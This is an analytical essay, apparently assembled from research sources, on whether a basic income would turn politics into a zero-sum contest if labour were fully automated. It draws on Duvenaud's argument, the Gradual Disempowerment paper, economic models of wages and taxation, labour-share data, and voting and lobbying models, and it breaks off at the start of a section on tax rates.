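# Would redistribution become zero-sum if labour were automated and people lived on a basic income?

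## The argument and what it assumes

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every member of a society, with no work or means test. Paying ten million people $1,000 a month, for instance, would cost $120 billion a year. People usually discuss UBI as a supplement to wages or a replacement for other benefits. It has a larger role in debates about advanced artificial intelligence. If machines did all paid work and most people owned little, UBI could be all they had to live on.

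In a market economy, a person can often get richer by making something that others want to buy, which need not leave anyone poorer. Some writers worry that if everyone lived on a state payment, a person could get richer only by persuading the state to pay them more, and the money would have to come out of somebody else's payment. They also worry that losing the payment could be fatal, since people would need it for food and housing. This argument combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the payment would be the only way to stay alive, whether withholding it would threaten life, and whether politics could no longer produce mutual gains.

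### Definitions

Full automation means that machines can do every kind of paid work, so an economy in which they can do only 990 out of 1,000 jobs is not fully automated. The definition covers only what machines can do, not whether employers still hire people or how much they pay them. Subsistence means the food, shelter, energy and care that a person needs to stay alive and healthy. If these cost $900 a month, someone who earns $600 a month cannot live on their wages alone.

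For the remaining terms, imagine two groups that each draw $50 million a year from a public fund.

- A conflict is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the others' loss. One group campaigns its way up to $60 million and the other drops to $40 million.
- A situation is positive-sum when all sides can gain together. The groups trade with each other, and each ends up with the equivalent of $55 million.
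- A conflict is negative-sum when it uses up part of what the sides are fighting over, so that together they lose. Each group spends $10 million on lobbying, the two campaigns cancel out, and each has $40 million left.

### Duvenaud's argument

In August 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, why liberalism might become a less attractive way to organise society once AI can do what people do. Duvenaud's main answer was that UBI is zero-sum. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours published the conversation in January 2026 as *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy*.

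For most of their lives, nearly everyone today can do work that somebody will pay for, and Duvenaud thinks this lets people be fairly relaxed about bad governments and economic upheaval. They can probably find work somewhere, and a person who loses all their money can "rebuild from scratch". Economists call this an outside option, meaning something a person can fall back on if a bargain fails. Without a market for labour, the only asset left would be capital, and someone who lost that would have no obvious way to get it back. Duvenaud adds that government redistribution is already a matter of life and death for many people, and that the stakes would rise.

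Duvenaud accepts the standard point about comparative advantage, that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, and he does not claim that human labour becomes worthless in principle. But he told 80,000 Hours that employers do not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour (and the law forbids it), and he expects firms to see adults in much the same way once machines are better and more reliable. Wiblin gave a harsher version, in which a machine does the job for less than it costs to feed a person.

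If UBI is a person's only income, the only way left to get ahead is to "convince the government to give your group more UBI". Duvenaud expects many citizens to become something like full-time activists, perhaps because they feel they have no choice. He compares them to baby birds cheeping in a nest, where food for one is less food for another. Wiblin suggested, and Duvenaud agreed, that people would have a reason to dislike each other's free speech and education, because more influential neighbours would be stronger rivals for the same money.

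A state can tolerate civil disobedience when most people have jobs to get back to. Duvenaud thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had unlimited time for it, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. The fight over redistribution could therefore leave everybody worse off through disorder or repression, though probably not through lost output, since the activists' time has no other market value in this scenario.

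He also fears that the state would have to rank ways of life. Today, people who want to surf all day or raise nine children mostly have to find the money themselves, so the government can largely avoid judging their choices. A government that hands out everyone's income needs some way of deciding who gets what. If it decides that one way of life deserves more support, each group has to argue that the others deserve less. He and Wiblin discuss the example of large families. Children who will never work are a cost to everyone else, so the state would probably have to limit births or limit who qualifies.

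One gap in this argument is that UBI, as people normally propose it, pays everyone the same, so nobody can lobby for their own group to get a larger payment than others. If a fund splits $1 million a month equally among 1,000 people, each gets $1,000, and one person can raise their own payment only by raising everybody's. The conflict would then be over who is eligible, since admitting another 100 people would cut each payment to about $909. Equal payments might also be hard to maintain, because someone who needs dialysis cannot live on a sum that keeps a healthy person comfortable. Duvenaud's fear therefore still applies, but to what UBI would turn into under political pressure.

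### His qualifications

Duvenaud raised two important objections himself. One was that people might jointly persuade the government, or whatever AI systems were in charge by then, to raise the payment for everyone. That would be normal positive-sum politics, and he conceded that his point "might not be a slam-dunk argument". But only the recipients would gain. If the economy produces $1,000 million and the fund grows from $100 million to $120 million, the machine owners' share falls from $900 million to $880 million. Whether the conflict is zero-sum therefore depends on who is counted, and a contest between recipients and owners would look rather different from one among the recipients.

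The total may also grow by itself, perhaps exponentially if machines colonise the solar system. Duvenaud still calls the contest zero-sum because citizens no longer affect how fast the total grows. The term is fair at any given moment, since the shares have to add up to the whole. But when the total grows, a group can lose share and still become richer. If its share falls from 50 to 30 per cent while the fund doubles from $100 million to $200 million, it goes from $50 million to $60 million. Losing would be deadly only if the group's share fell to almost nothing or necessities became much more expensive. Duvenaud thinks the latter could happen eventually, once the machine economy has doubled often enough for land or energy to become scarce again.

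The bullet-point summary that Wiblin published with the interview leaves out both qualifications and describes groups fighting over a fixed pie. The qualifications matter because critics have attacked the fixed pie directly. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) discuss a related claim that parties may have no mutually beneficial trades left once they have divided the resources of outer space. They answer that specialisation and innovation would still create gains, even if the pie were the entire universe. For example, one civilisation could work on propulsion while another worked on turning matter into computers. This is a good answer for parties that can produce something, but it helps people on a basic income only if they too have something to offer, which Duvenaud doubts.

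Duvenaud also worried that people would apply his argument to the present. He said it would be "a huge tragedy" if the podcast led people to think they were already in a zero-sum game and needed to fight more. He thinks the benefits of letting other people get rich or choose their own religion are unintuitive, and that societies took a long time to learn them. He wants people to protect those norms until things change a lot.

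### States that no longer need their citizens' taxes

Duvenaud's image of baby birds describes competition among citizens. He also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which is about the relation between citizens and the state, and bears more on whether a state would withhold a payment than on how citizens would divide one. The paper argues that states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Governments have needed workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund the state and soldiers to defend it, and the paper attributes much of the spread of public education and political rights to this need. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits. The state would then have less reason to educate its citizens or encourage their inventiveness, and less to lose by rolling back their civil liberties.

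The paper's precedent is the rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from resources such as oil and not on taxing its people's work. (Duvenaud gave Saudi Arabia as the worrying example and Norway as the case of "the same thing done well".)

This makes UBI an awkward remedy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could let people share in economic growth after they lost their wages. But they think it shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People who once had some economic influence over the government would depend on it for income, which would give it economic leverage over them. Their votes alone would have to provide the influence that votes, taxes and labour now provide together, and automated police and armies could also weaken the threat of revolt.

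Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with rentier states is a mistake. They rely on Hazem Beblawi's account, in which a rentier state's income must come mainly from outside the domestic economy and only a small part of the population helps to collect it. A Gulf government that owns its oil fits that description, but a government that taxes privately owned AI does not, because the owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike today. Goldstein and Salib also expect voters to demand redistribution, since voters "do not want to starve", and they expect generous redistribution to spread the ownership of AI. Even if a single company owned all the AI labour, a majority could vote to expropriate it, which would hurt growth but leave voters in control.

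The point about Beblawi seems right, but it shows only that the state would depend on the owners of AI, which gives no leverage to people who own none. In Goldstein and Salib's account, the vote protects those people, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes will count for less when people have no other leverage. Ownership also won't spread very far if the payment barely covers subsistence, because recipients will have nothing left to invest. The reply is most convincing if a country introduces a generous payment early, while its elections still work.

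### The premises

The whole argument rests on five premises, and each could fail while the others held.

1. Wages fall below subsistence. Full automation does not guarantee this. Goldstein and Salib point out that human wages could even rise with the abilities of the machines, so long as there is plenty of valuable work and the machines are not short of inputs. The effect reverses if the inputs that machines run short of are ones that people need to stay alive.
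2. Most people own little capital. Duvenaud's example in 2025 was that an ordinary person could not directly invest in Anthropic or xAI, which were then private companies. The economist Phil Trammell, interviewed for Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, also thinks that the privatisation of returns is already concentrating wealth.
3. People cannot provide for themselves. They lack the land, energy or machines to make what they need, and they have no relatives or charities able to step in.
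4. The state sets the payment. Politicians or officials decide how much to pay and to whom, and they can change their minds.
5. Recipients do not affect total output. Nothing they do makes the economy larger or smaller, whether by working, by refusing to cooperate or by voting for better policies.

The claim that UBI would be the only way for people to subsist assumes that they have low wages, little capital and no means of providing for themselves. All three conditions must hold, because a person with a living wage, an adequate dividend or a productive farm has another way to live. The claim does not depend on who sets the payment or whether the recipients add anything to output.

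The claim that withholding the payment would threaten life assumes all of that, and also that somebody can withhold it, so here the state's control does matter. If a fund paid out under a rule that no government could alter, people might depend on it completely without having an official to fear. The length of the interruption also matters, since a few months' savings can make a missed payment only an inconvenience.

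The claim about zero-sum politics rests on different assumptions, namely that the state controls the shares and that the recipients have no effect on the total. It does not require poverty, since well-paid people can also have a zero-sum fight over a fixed grant. Politics could still be positive-sum among people who would die without UBI, if their education or cooperation made the economy even slightly more productive.

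Even together, the five premises do not quite establish that politics would be zero-sum, because the same amount of money can produce different amounts of welfare. For example, the two groups from earlier, with $50 million each, could split the cost of a flood wall that costs $10 million and is worth $10 million to each group. Each would then have $45 million in cash and a wall worth $10 million to it, which is better than the $50 million it started with.

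## What economic models and labour-market data say about the end of paid work

The claim that a basic income would be people's only means of living assumes that wages fall below subsistence once machines can do every kind of paid work. In some economists' models of this situation, however, the average wage ends up at least as high as it was before automation began. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls almost to zero in these models, but total income grows enough to make up for it.

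### Restrepo's model of an automated economy

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, presents one such model. He assumes that AI systems will eventually be able to do every kind of work if they have enough compute, meaning the calculating capacity of chips and data centres, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Any work can then be measured by the compute needed to do it. If a machine needs 50 units of compute to do what an accountant does in an hour, an hour of the accountant's time and 50 units of compute are interchangeable. Restrepo includes physical work, since computers can control machines. He also includes work that seems to need a human touch, because he thinks enough compute could make up for its absence, though perhaps the amount required would be more than anyone would want to use.

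Restrepo classes work as "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. Producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Other work is "supplementary". The economy could grow forever with the same number of potters and judges, for example, and their pay would not have to rise without limit. Restrepo suggests that academic economics may also be supplementary.

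Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Comparative advantage doesn't permanently reserve any bottleneck for people. Suppose machines do all the farming and people do all the trucking. As compute grows, farm output keeps doubling while the number of drivers stays the same, so food piles up at the farms. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to use some of the compute for trucking.

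Before that point labour and compute multiply each other, in the sense that a farm without drivers sells nothing however good its machines are. Afterwards they simply add up. A driver contributes exactly what the compute that could replace them would have contributed, and if all the drivers stayed at home, the machines would carry on. With a single type of worker, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is human labour measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is what one unit of compute produces. (The full model allows for different skills and adds a separate term for supplementary work that machines leave to people.)

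This also sets the wage. No employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, and competition between employers stops the wage from falling much below that. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost; otherwise, automating their jobs would be worthwhile.

Let A and H both equal 1, and suppose that the state guarantees people a floor of 0.5, half the wage.

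| Compute (Q) | Output (Y) | Wage | Labour share | Floor of 0.5 as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The labour share falls from 50 per cent of output to 0.1 per cent, although nobody's pay falls. The cost of the income floor also falls, from 25 per cent of output to 0.05 per cent.

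Restrepo's own figures are far more extreme. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the computers in the economy might one day perform 10⁵⁴. At the higher brain estimate, ten billion people would perform 10²⁸ operations a second, so the labour share could fall to about one part in 10²⁶. A 2023 estimate put the world's computers at only about 10²¹ operations a second, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Knowing how to automate a job therefore doesn't mean having enough compute to automate it everywhere, and Restrepo's model treats the two separately.

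To argue that workers as a group do not lose, he imagines a representative 1 per cent of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing things as people did before. They would earn what they used to earn, since they need only each other's labour. If the automated economy paid them less than that, moving them to the zone would raise total output, which is impossible if the market already uses everyone efficiently. Total wages therefore cannot be lower than before automation.

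If this is right, UBI would be a supplement to wages even under full automation. Someone with a wage of 1 and a payment of 0.5 would lose a third of their income if the state withheld the payment, but they could still live on their wage. In politics, however, people would have almost no economic leverage as a group. In the last row of the table, a strike by every worker in the country would cut output by only 0.1 per cent. Restrepo's title refers to this, since half of us could stop working and output would hardly change.

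### Wages that rise and then collapse

Restrepo's guarantee compares full automation with no automation, and today's economy is somewhere in between. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) therefore doubt that workers would gain from further automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

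An earlier model shows how much the starting point matters. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by the compute a machine needs to perform them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can perform all the tasks humans can.) Machines take over the tasks that need the least compute first, then the more demanding ones. Because the tasks depend on each other, a shortage of one holds back the rest.

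Workers earn good money as long as they are scarcer than machines. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital for every unit of labour, so each automated task has about three times as much capital as each remaining task has labour. If machines took over 82 per cent of tasks and nobody built more machines, these amounts would be equal. Labour would no longer be scarce, and the wage would fall to what a unit of capital earns. Building more machines raises this threshold, to 90 per cent if there are 9 units of capital per unit of labour. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

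Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

- Machines take over a constant 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep up, more or less.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth reaches 18 per cent a year.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
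- A burst of automation leaves behind a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, but they begin to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make labour scarce again.

The model's parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4 and a wage of 0.5 after the collapse. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, that is a cut to about $21,000. The same equations give a wage of 0.5 without automation, so Restrepo's guarantee holds in this model, but workers still lose nearly two-thirds of their starting wage.

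Neither model has a subsistence line, so they can't be used to judge whether 0.5 is enough to live on. In a rich country, $21,000 means poverty for many households but not starvation. The same proportional cut would reduce a $15,000 income to about $5,300.

Averages can also obscure losses in particular occupations. Restrepo distinguishes between a transition limited by compute and one limited by know-how. If compute is scarce, machines replace people gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but researchers are still working out how to automate each task, each success can affect an occupation suddenly, and workers unavoidably take a pay cut once machines can do the last task that only those workers could do.

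Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a similar split in a model of partial automation. The pay of workers whom AI can replace, such as routine coders and translators, falls in absolute terms. The pay of workers such as nurses and managers, who in this model use AI without competing with it, keeps pace with GDP, and the pay of those who build AI grows faster. Because output grows, taxes on those who gain could in principle leave every group of workers better off. Such redistribution would be positive-sum compared with life before AI, though the groups would still disagree about the tax rate.

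Some work may stay human because people want it that way. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where the human struggle is much of what spectators pay for. Korinek and Suh point to "nostalgic" jobs, such as priests and judges, and find that enough of them can keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. They also find that slowing automation would benefit workers but cause a growing loss of output.

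Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow in any case, partly because closing the gaps between AI and human abilities might take vastly more compute. In August 2025 the best AI system scored 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules, against a human average of 62 per cent. The compute argument now looks weaker, because by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Their other reason is that automation may remain too expensive. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would still make sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This argument depends on how fast AI gets cheaper rather than on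 what it can do.

### Hiring costs, land and energy

In Restrepo's model, a worker who saves an employer $10 worth of compute an hour can earn $10 an hour. Real employees need supervision, insurance and somewhere to work, and they make mistakes that someone has to fix. If all this costs $4 an hour, the employer can offer $6. If it costs $12, the employer would turn down even a worker who offered to work for nothing. This is the logic behind Duvenaud's remark about 12-year-olds. These costs could easily rise with automation, because a slow or unreliable person does more damage in a fast and reliable process.

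Hiring costs alone would not necessarily leave people destitute. A plumber, a teacher and a farmer whom no automated firm wants to employ can still work for one another, as in Restrepo's AI-free zone. People did so before AI, when employees were just as much trouble to supervise. They would have no livelihood at all only if something also stopped them from running an economy of their own.

Scale could be one such obstacle. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so 1 per cent of the workers can produce 1 per cent of the previous output. But a thousand people on their own could not make their proportional share of antibiotics or tractors. Thompson and colleagues criticise the assumption for ruling out many important economic phenomena. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how income is divided. Workers might then not receive the value of what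 they contribute, and might need transfers to live on.

Land and energy are a more serious obstacle. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the AI-free zone would have to compete for them with the automated economy. One version of Korinek and Suh's model includes a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, whose owners receive 10 per cent of output. Suppose there is one unit of land and one unit of labour, machines can do all the work, and the number of machines grows from 1 to 999. Output rises from 1.9 to 501 and the rent on the land rises from 0.19 to 50, but the wage falls from 0.84 to 0.45. The amount of land a worker's wage can rent falls from four and a half units to less than a hundredth of one.

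People need land and energy for food, housing and heat, so in this version someone with a job could buy machine-made goods cheaply and still be unable to afford a meal. The fixed resource also makes a wage collapse much harder to avoid. With it, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, where automation is never complete, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years.

Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which seems plausible for energy but harder to believe for farmland. He also points out that wages and land rents combined would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the example, the total rises from about 1 to 51. But many people own no land, whereas everyone owns their own labour. The gain would go to landowners, and a tenant would be worse off in the way Duvenaud fears.

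I would therefore put more weight on land and energy than on what machines can do when judging whether UBI could become the only route to subsistence. There is little sign of this problem so far. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, a share that has historically been fairly flat and may take a long time to rise much.

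### Paying for a basic income

If wages do collapse, the state needs something other than wages to tax. A 50 per cent tax on wages would fund the floor of 0.5 in every row of the table above, but only by taking the money from the people who receive it. (A UBI might also lead people to work less, although experiments have generally found small effects.)

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the problem into two stages. In the first, AI is displacing workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so a tax on consumption can raise much of the revenue. In the second, autonomous AI systems both produce and use most of the output, and a consumption tax is no longer enough. If 90 per cent of output goes into building more data centres and robots, the tax reaches only the other 10 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI systems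 to harvesting a growing resource. As with a forest, taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future.

Growiec and colleagues survey a wider range of taxes. In their model, AI software becomes so abundant that it earns almost nothing, while physical capital, including compute and robots, earns nearly all income. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, would therefore raise money in the early years, but its revenue would then decline.

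| Tax base | Prospects under full automation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Shrink with the labour share | The tax takes money from the people it should help |
| AI services, for example through a token tax | Fade as software becomes abundant | Firms can manipulate the price of the service |
| Consumption | Useful in the transition | Poorer households pay more of their income, and machines may come to use most of the output |
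| Capital, including compute and robots | Grows towards the whole of income | Owners can move it abroad or hide it |
| Land and energy | Both stay necessary, and land cannot leave | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today |

Compensating displaced workers may be hardest at the start. Jackson and Kanik model a monopolist that sells AI and find that its profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces. A tax on those profits would not cover the compensation, so the state would also have to tax the workers who benefit from AI. Later the profits exceed the losses and could fund the compensation alone. A government that waits until AI companies can pay for all of it could leave displaced workers short of money for years.

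Growiec and colleagues point out that a basic income fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, and propose linking it to total output or to income from capital. If the payment started at 25 per cent of output and rose by 2 per cent a year while output grew by 18 per cent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, recipients would be 22 per cent richer after ten years, but their share of output would have fallen to about 6 per cent. If their share had stayed at 25 per cent, their income would have grown more than fivefold.

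To keep people alive, the payment has to rise as fast as the cost of food, housing and energy, whatever happens to its share of output. In the example with land, rent and output both rise about 270-fold, so a payment linked to output would always cover the rent on the same amount of land, while a fixed payment would eventually cover the rent on almost none. In the simpler model without land, a fixed payment would always buy the same meals.

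The cost of indexing also depends heavily on which target the state picks. If natural resources still earned 5 per cent of income, they would bring in 50 in the last row of the first table. A fixed floor of 0.5 would take only a hundredth of that. Giving people a quarter of output would take 250, five times what natural resources earn, and the rest would have to come from capital.

This gives the owners of capital a reason to fight the index. Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than output. Nobody has to cut a payment for this to work. Parliament only needs to leave the formula alone, or to choose a weak one at the start. (Giving people shares in the capital itself would index their income automatically.)

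Owners can also move their capital abroad. Suppose the capital in a country earns $1,000 million a year and the state takes 25 per cent, or $250 million. If the state raises the rate to 50 per cent and 40 per cent of the capital leaves, it collects half of the remaining $600 million, or $300 million. Recipients gain $50 million, but the country loses $400 million of capital income. Because the tax rate changes the total income available, the conflict is not zero-sum, and voters who understand this have a reason to limit the rate.

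International agreement on tax rates would help, and so would taxing things that cannot move, such as the land under a data centre. Growiec and colleagues also discuss basing companies' contributions on their sales in a country, and selling permits for robots and compute before anyone builds them, because evasion is harder at that stage. Countries that own little AI have a different problem, because much of the income from the machines their people use goes to foreigners. They could struggle to fund even a fair UBI, because most of the money for it could be in California or China.

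### Labour-market data to late 2026

The labour share in the United States fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, which uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data. It fell again to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A related series for the whole business sector, FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), fell at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the second quarter and 2.9 per cent in the third.

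Another measure is workers' pay and benefits as a share of all US income. It fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, and 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which it was below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which cites the Commerce Department. The two percentages have different denominators, so the gap between them is not a fall from one quarter to the next.

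These records are striking, but a share of about half matches only the first row of Restrepo's table. From 2000 to mid-2026 the Bureau's figure fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year. It would take 125 years to reach zero at that rate, or about 15 at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. Neither number is a forecast. One quarter is a very short period, and the business-sector share was still rising at the end of 2025.

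AI also cannot explain most of the decline in the labour share. GDN Online notes that the share has been falling for decades and names weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Q2 productivity and costs release* (2026) reports that output rose by 1.7 per cent in the second quarter, while hours worked rose by 0.3 per cent. It lists early effects of AI as one possible reason output grew faster, along with efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. Because hours still rose, these figures do not show paid work coming to an end.

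Wages can rise while the labour share falls, since the average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent while output per worker rises from $100,000 to $150,000, the average wage rises from $60,000 to $75,000. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share contributed about 16 per cent of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced the share also raised output. They think further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

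Their estimate assumes competitive markets. If the share falls because companies have gained market power, wages go down. The estimate also describes economies in which machines still needed people, so it is weak evidence of what happens beyond Korinek and Suh's threshold. Autor and Kausik warn that higher average wages can come with lower pay in some sectors and more inequality.

National averages could miss the first occupations to suffer, for which payroll records provide the best evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses data from ADP, a large US payroll company, to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed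 work. The researchers tried to rule out employers' business troubles as the cause. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay changed much less than employment did.

This looks like what would happen if firms stopped hiring beginners for tasks that AI can do. But the decline is relative and limited to one age group in some occupations, and the young people affected can look for other work. A Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found even less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The two results are compatible if AI mostly harms people who never get hired. Both studies used data from before 2026, so they cannot show the effects of this year's much more capable systems.

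Employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million US job cuts announced in 2025, or less than 5 per cent, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The count relies on what employers choose to say, and an executive may prefer to blame AI when the real problem is weak sales. It also leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring.

All of this is far from a world in which most people cannot earn a living. But good wage figures are weaker evidence than they seem that this will last, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario wages grow until shortly before they collapse. The share of tasks that machines can do, and how quickly companies are building those machines, would give an earlier warning.

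## Models of dividing a fixed sum by voting and lobbying

If a state payment became most people's only income, they would need some way to divide it. Economists and political scientists have studied a very simple version of this problem, in which a group divides a fixed sum by voting or lobbying. Their models mostly support Duvenaud's fears as long as the state can pay some people more than others. If everyone has to get the same amount, much of the conflict disappears and the rest is about other questions.

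### Dividing money by majority vote

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo share $300 by majority vote, and that each of them votes for whichever proposal gives them more.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority that prefers the next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $150 | $0 | Ben and Cleo |
| 2 | $0 | $200 | $100 | Ana and Cleo |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $200 | Ana and Ben, who go back to proposal 1 |

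The voting can go round like this forever, and someone has nothing at every step. Starting from an equal split doesn't prevent this, since Ana and Ben both prefer proposal 1 to $100 each. Two people can overturn any division, because somebody must have some money and the other two can always vote to take it and share it.

In ordinary politics, people may put up with such cycles because they expect to be on the winning side eventually. That expectation does little to help someone who needs the money for food. If Cleo's savings last three months, a year without a payment could kill her before she is on the winning side.

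The outcome can be even more lopsided in a model by the political scientist Anastassios Kalandrakis, where each year's division stays in force until a majority replaces it. In the long run, whoever makes the proposal can take everything. Suppose Ana has all $300 and Ben proposes to take it all himself. Cleo gets nothing either way and so has no reason to vote against him.

Real legislatures have rules about who may propose what, and these can stop the cycling. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) modelled a legislature in which a random draw picks one member to propose a division and the others can only accept or reject it, with a new draw if they reject it. Ana, Ben and Cleo have equal chances in any new draw, so each can expect $100 on average from waiting. If Ana makes the first proposal and nobody minds waiting, she can win Ben's vote by offering him $100, give Cleo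 nothing and keep $200.

In general the proposer keeps a share of

1 − δ(n − 1)/2n

where n is the number of members and δ is what a dollar in the next round is worth to them today. With three fully patient members (δ = 1) this comes to two thirds. With 101 of them, the proposer keeps just over half, 50 partners get about 1 per cent each, and the other 50 get nothing. Impatience makes votes cheaper. If the three members value a delayed dollar at only 50 cents, Ana can buy Ben's vote for $50 and keep $250, which is a bad sign for people who can't wait for their next payment.

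These predictions depend on who may make proposals and whether others may amend them, as Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2000) stress in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. Real politicians also seem to share more evenly with their partners than the model implies. According to *Nominal Bargaining Power*, a paper on laboratory tests of the model, studies of coalition governments have found that parties get cabinet posts roughly in proportion to the votes they contribute, without the large bonus that the model predicts for the prime minister's party. But these studies concern sharing within a coalition, so they give no reason to expect a larger share for those outside it.

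### Lobbying for a larger share

Duvenaud expects many people on a basic income to become full-time activists. A formula that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced can help to test this. It assumes that a group's chance of winning a prize, or its share of the prize, equals its share of everything the groups spend on the contest. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of such models, derives what n equally strong groups will spend when each responds sensibly to the others. For a prize worth V, their total effort is

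(n − 1)V/n

If ten groups compete for $100 million, they spend $9 million each, or $90 million together. Each can expect to win a tenth of the prize, or $10 million, so its expected net gain is $1 million. No group can do better by changing only its own spending. If one group cut its spending to $8 million, its expected winnings would fall to $8.99 million, and if it spent $10 million, they would rise to only $10.99 million. In both cases, its expected net gain would be slightly less than $1 million.

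| Competing groups | Spending per group | Total spending | Left for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25m | $50m | $25m |
| 10 | $9m | $90m | $1m |
| 100 | $0.99m | $99m | $0.01m |

On these assumptions the contest is negative-sum, since the ten groups could have had $10 million each without lobbying. The losses are limited, though. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, a review of research on lobbying for privileges, point out that groups would spend more than the prize is worth only if driven by emotion or some other irrational influence.

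The formula also gives some support to the prediction about activists. It fixes the cost of the effort, so people put in more hours when their time is worth less. For example, $9 million pays for 150 activists working full-time for a year if they could otherwise earn $30 an hour, and 1,500 if their time is worth only $3 an hour.

But activism would also be less wasteful if labour were automated. Hillman and Long count lobbying as a social loss because the time and resources could have produced something else, which would hardly be true of the time of activists whom nobody would employ. Lobbying could still be wasteful if groups paid AI systems to do it, since the compute would have other uses.

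Tullock noticed that there was less lobbying than his theory seemed to imply. According to Hillman and Long, one reason he gave was that people often lobby in groups for benefits that all the members share, so each member can leave the work to others. Suppose each of the ten groups has a million members, who would each get $100 if their group won the $100 million prize. If all the members decide alone how much to contribute and count only their own gain, the ten groups together spend $90 rather than $90 million.

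That figure is far too low as a forecast, because people join organisations, put pressure on each other and sometimes enjoy politics. It shows that the amount of waste depends on how well groups get their members to contribute. People who had plenty of free time and depended on the outcome for food might become good at getting each other to contribute.

The amount spent on lobbying also depends on how easily officials give in. If a group's influence grows only with the square root of its spending, the ten groups spend $45 million in total instead of $90 million. Hillman and Long think losses are smaller in rich democracies, partly because voters and the press can punish politicians who openly hand out favours. Tullock gave the example of a city that runs nearly empty buses because it could not get away with paying the drivers to do nothing. Autocracies have fewer of these restraints and fewer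 people to persuade.

### The tax rate that recipients would choose

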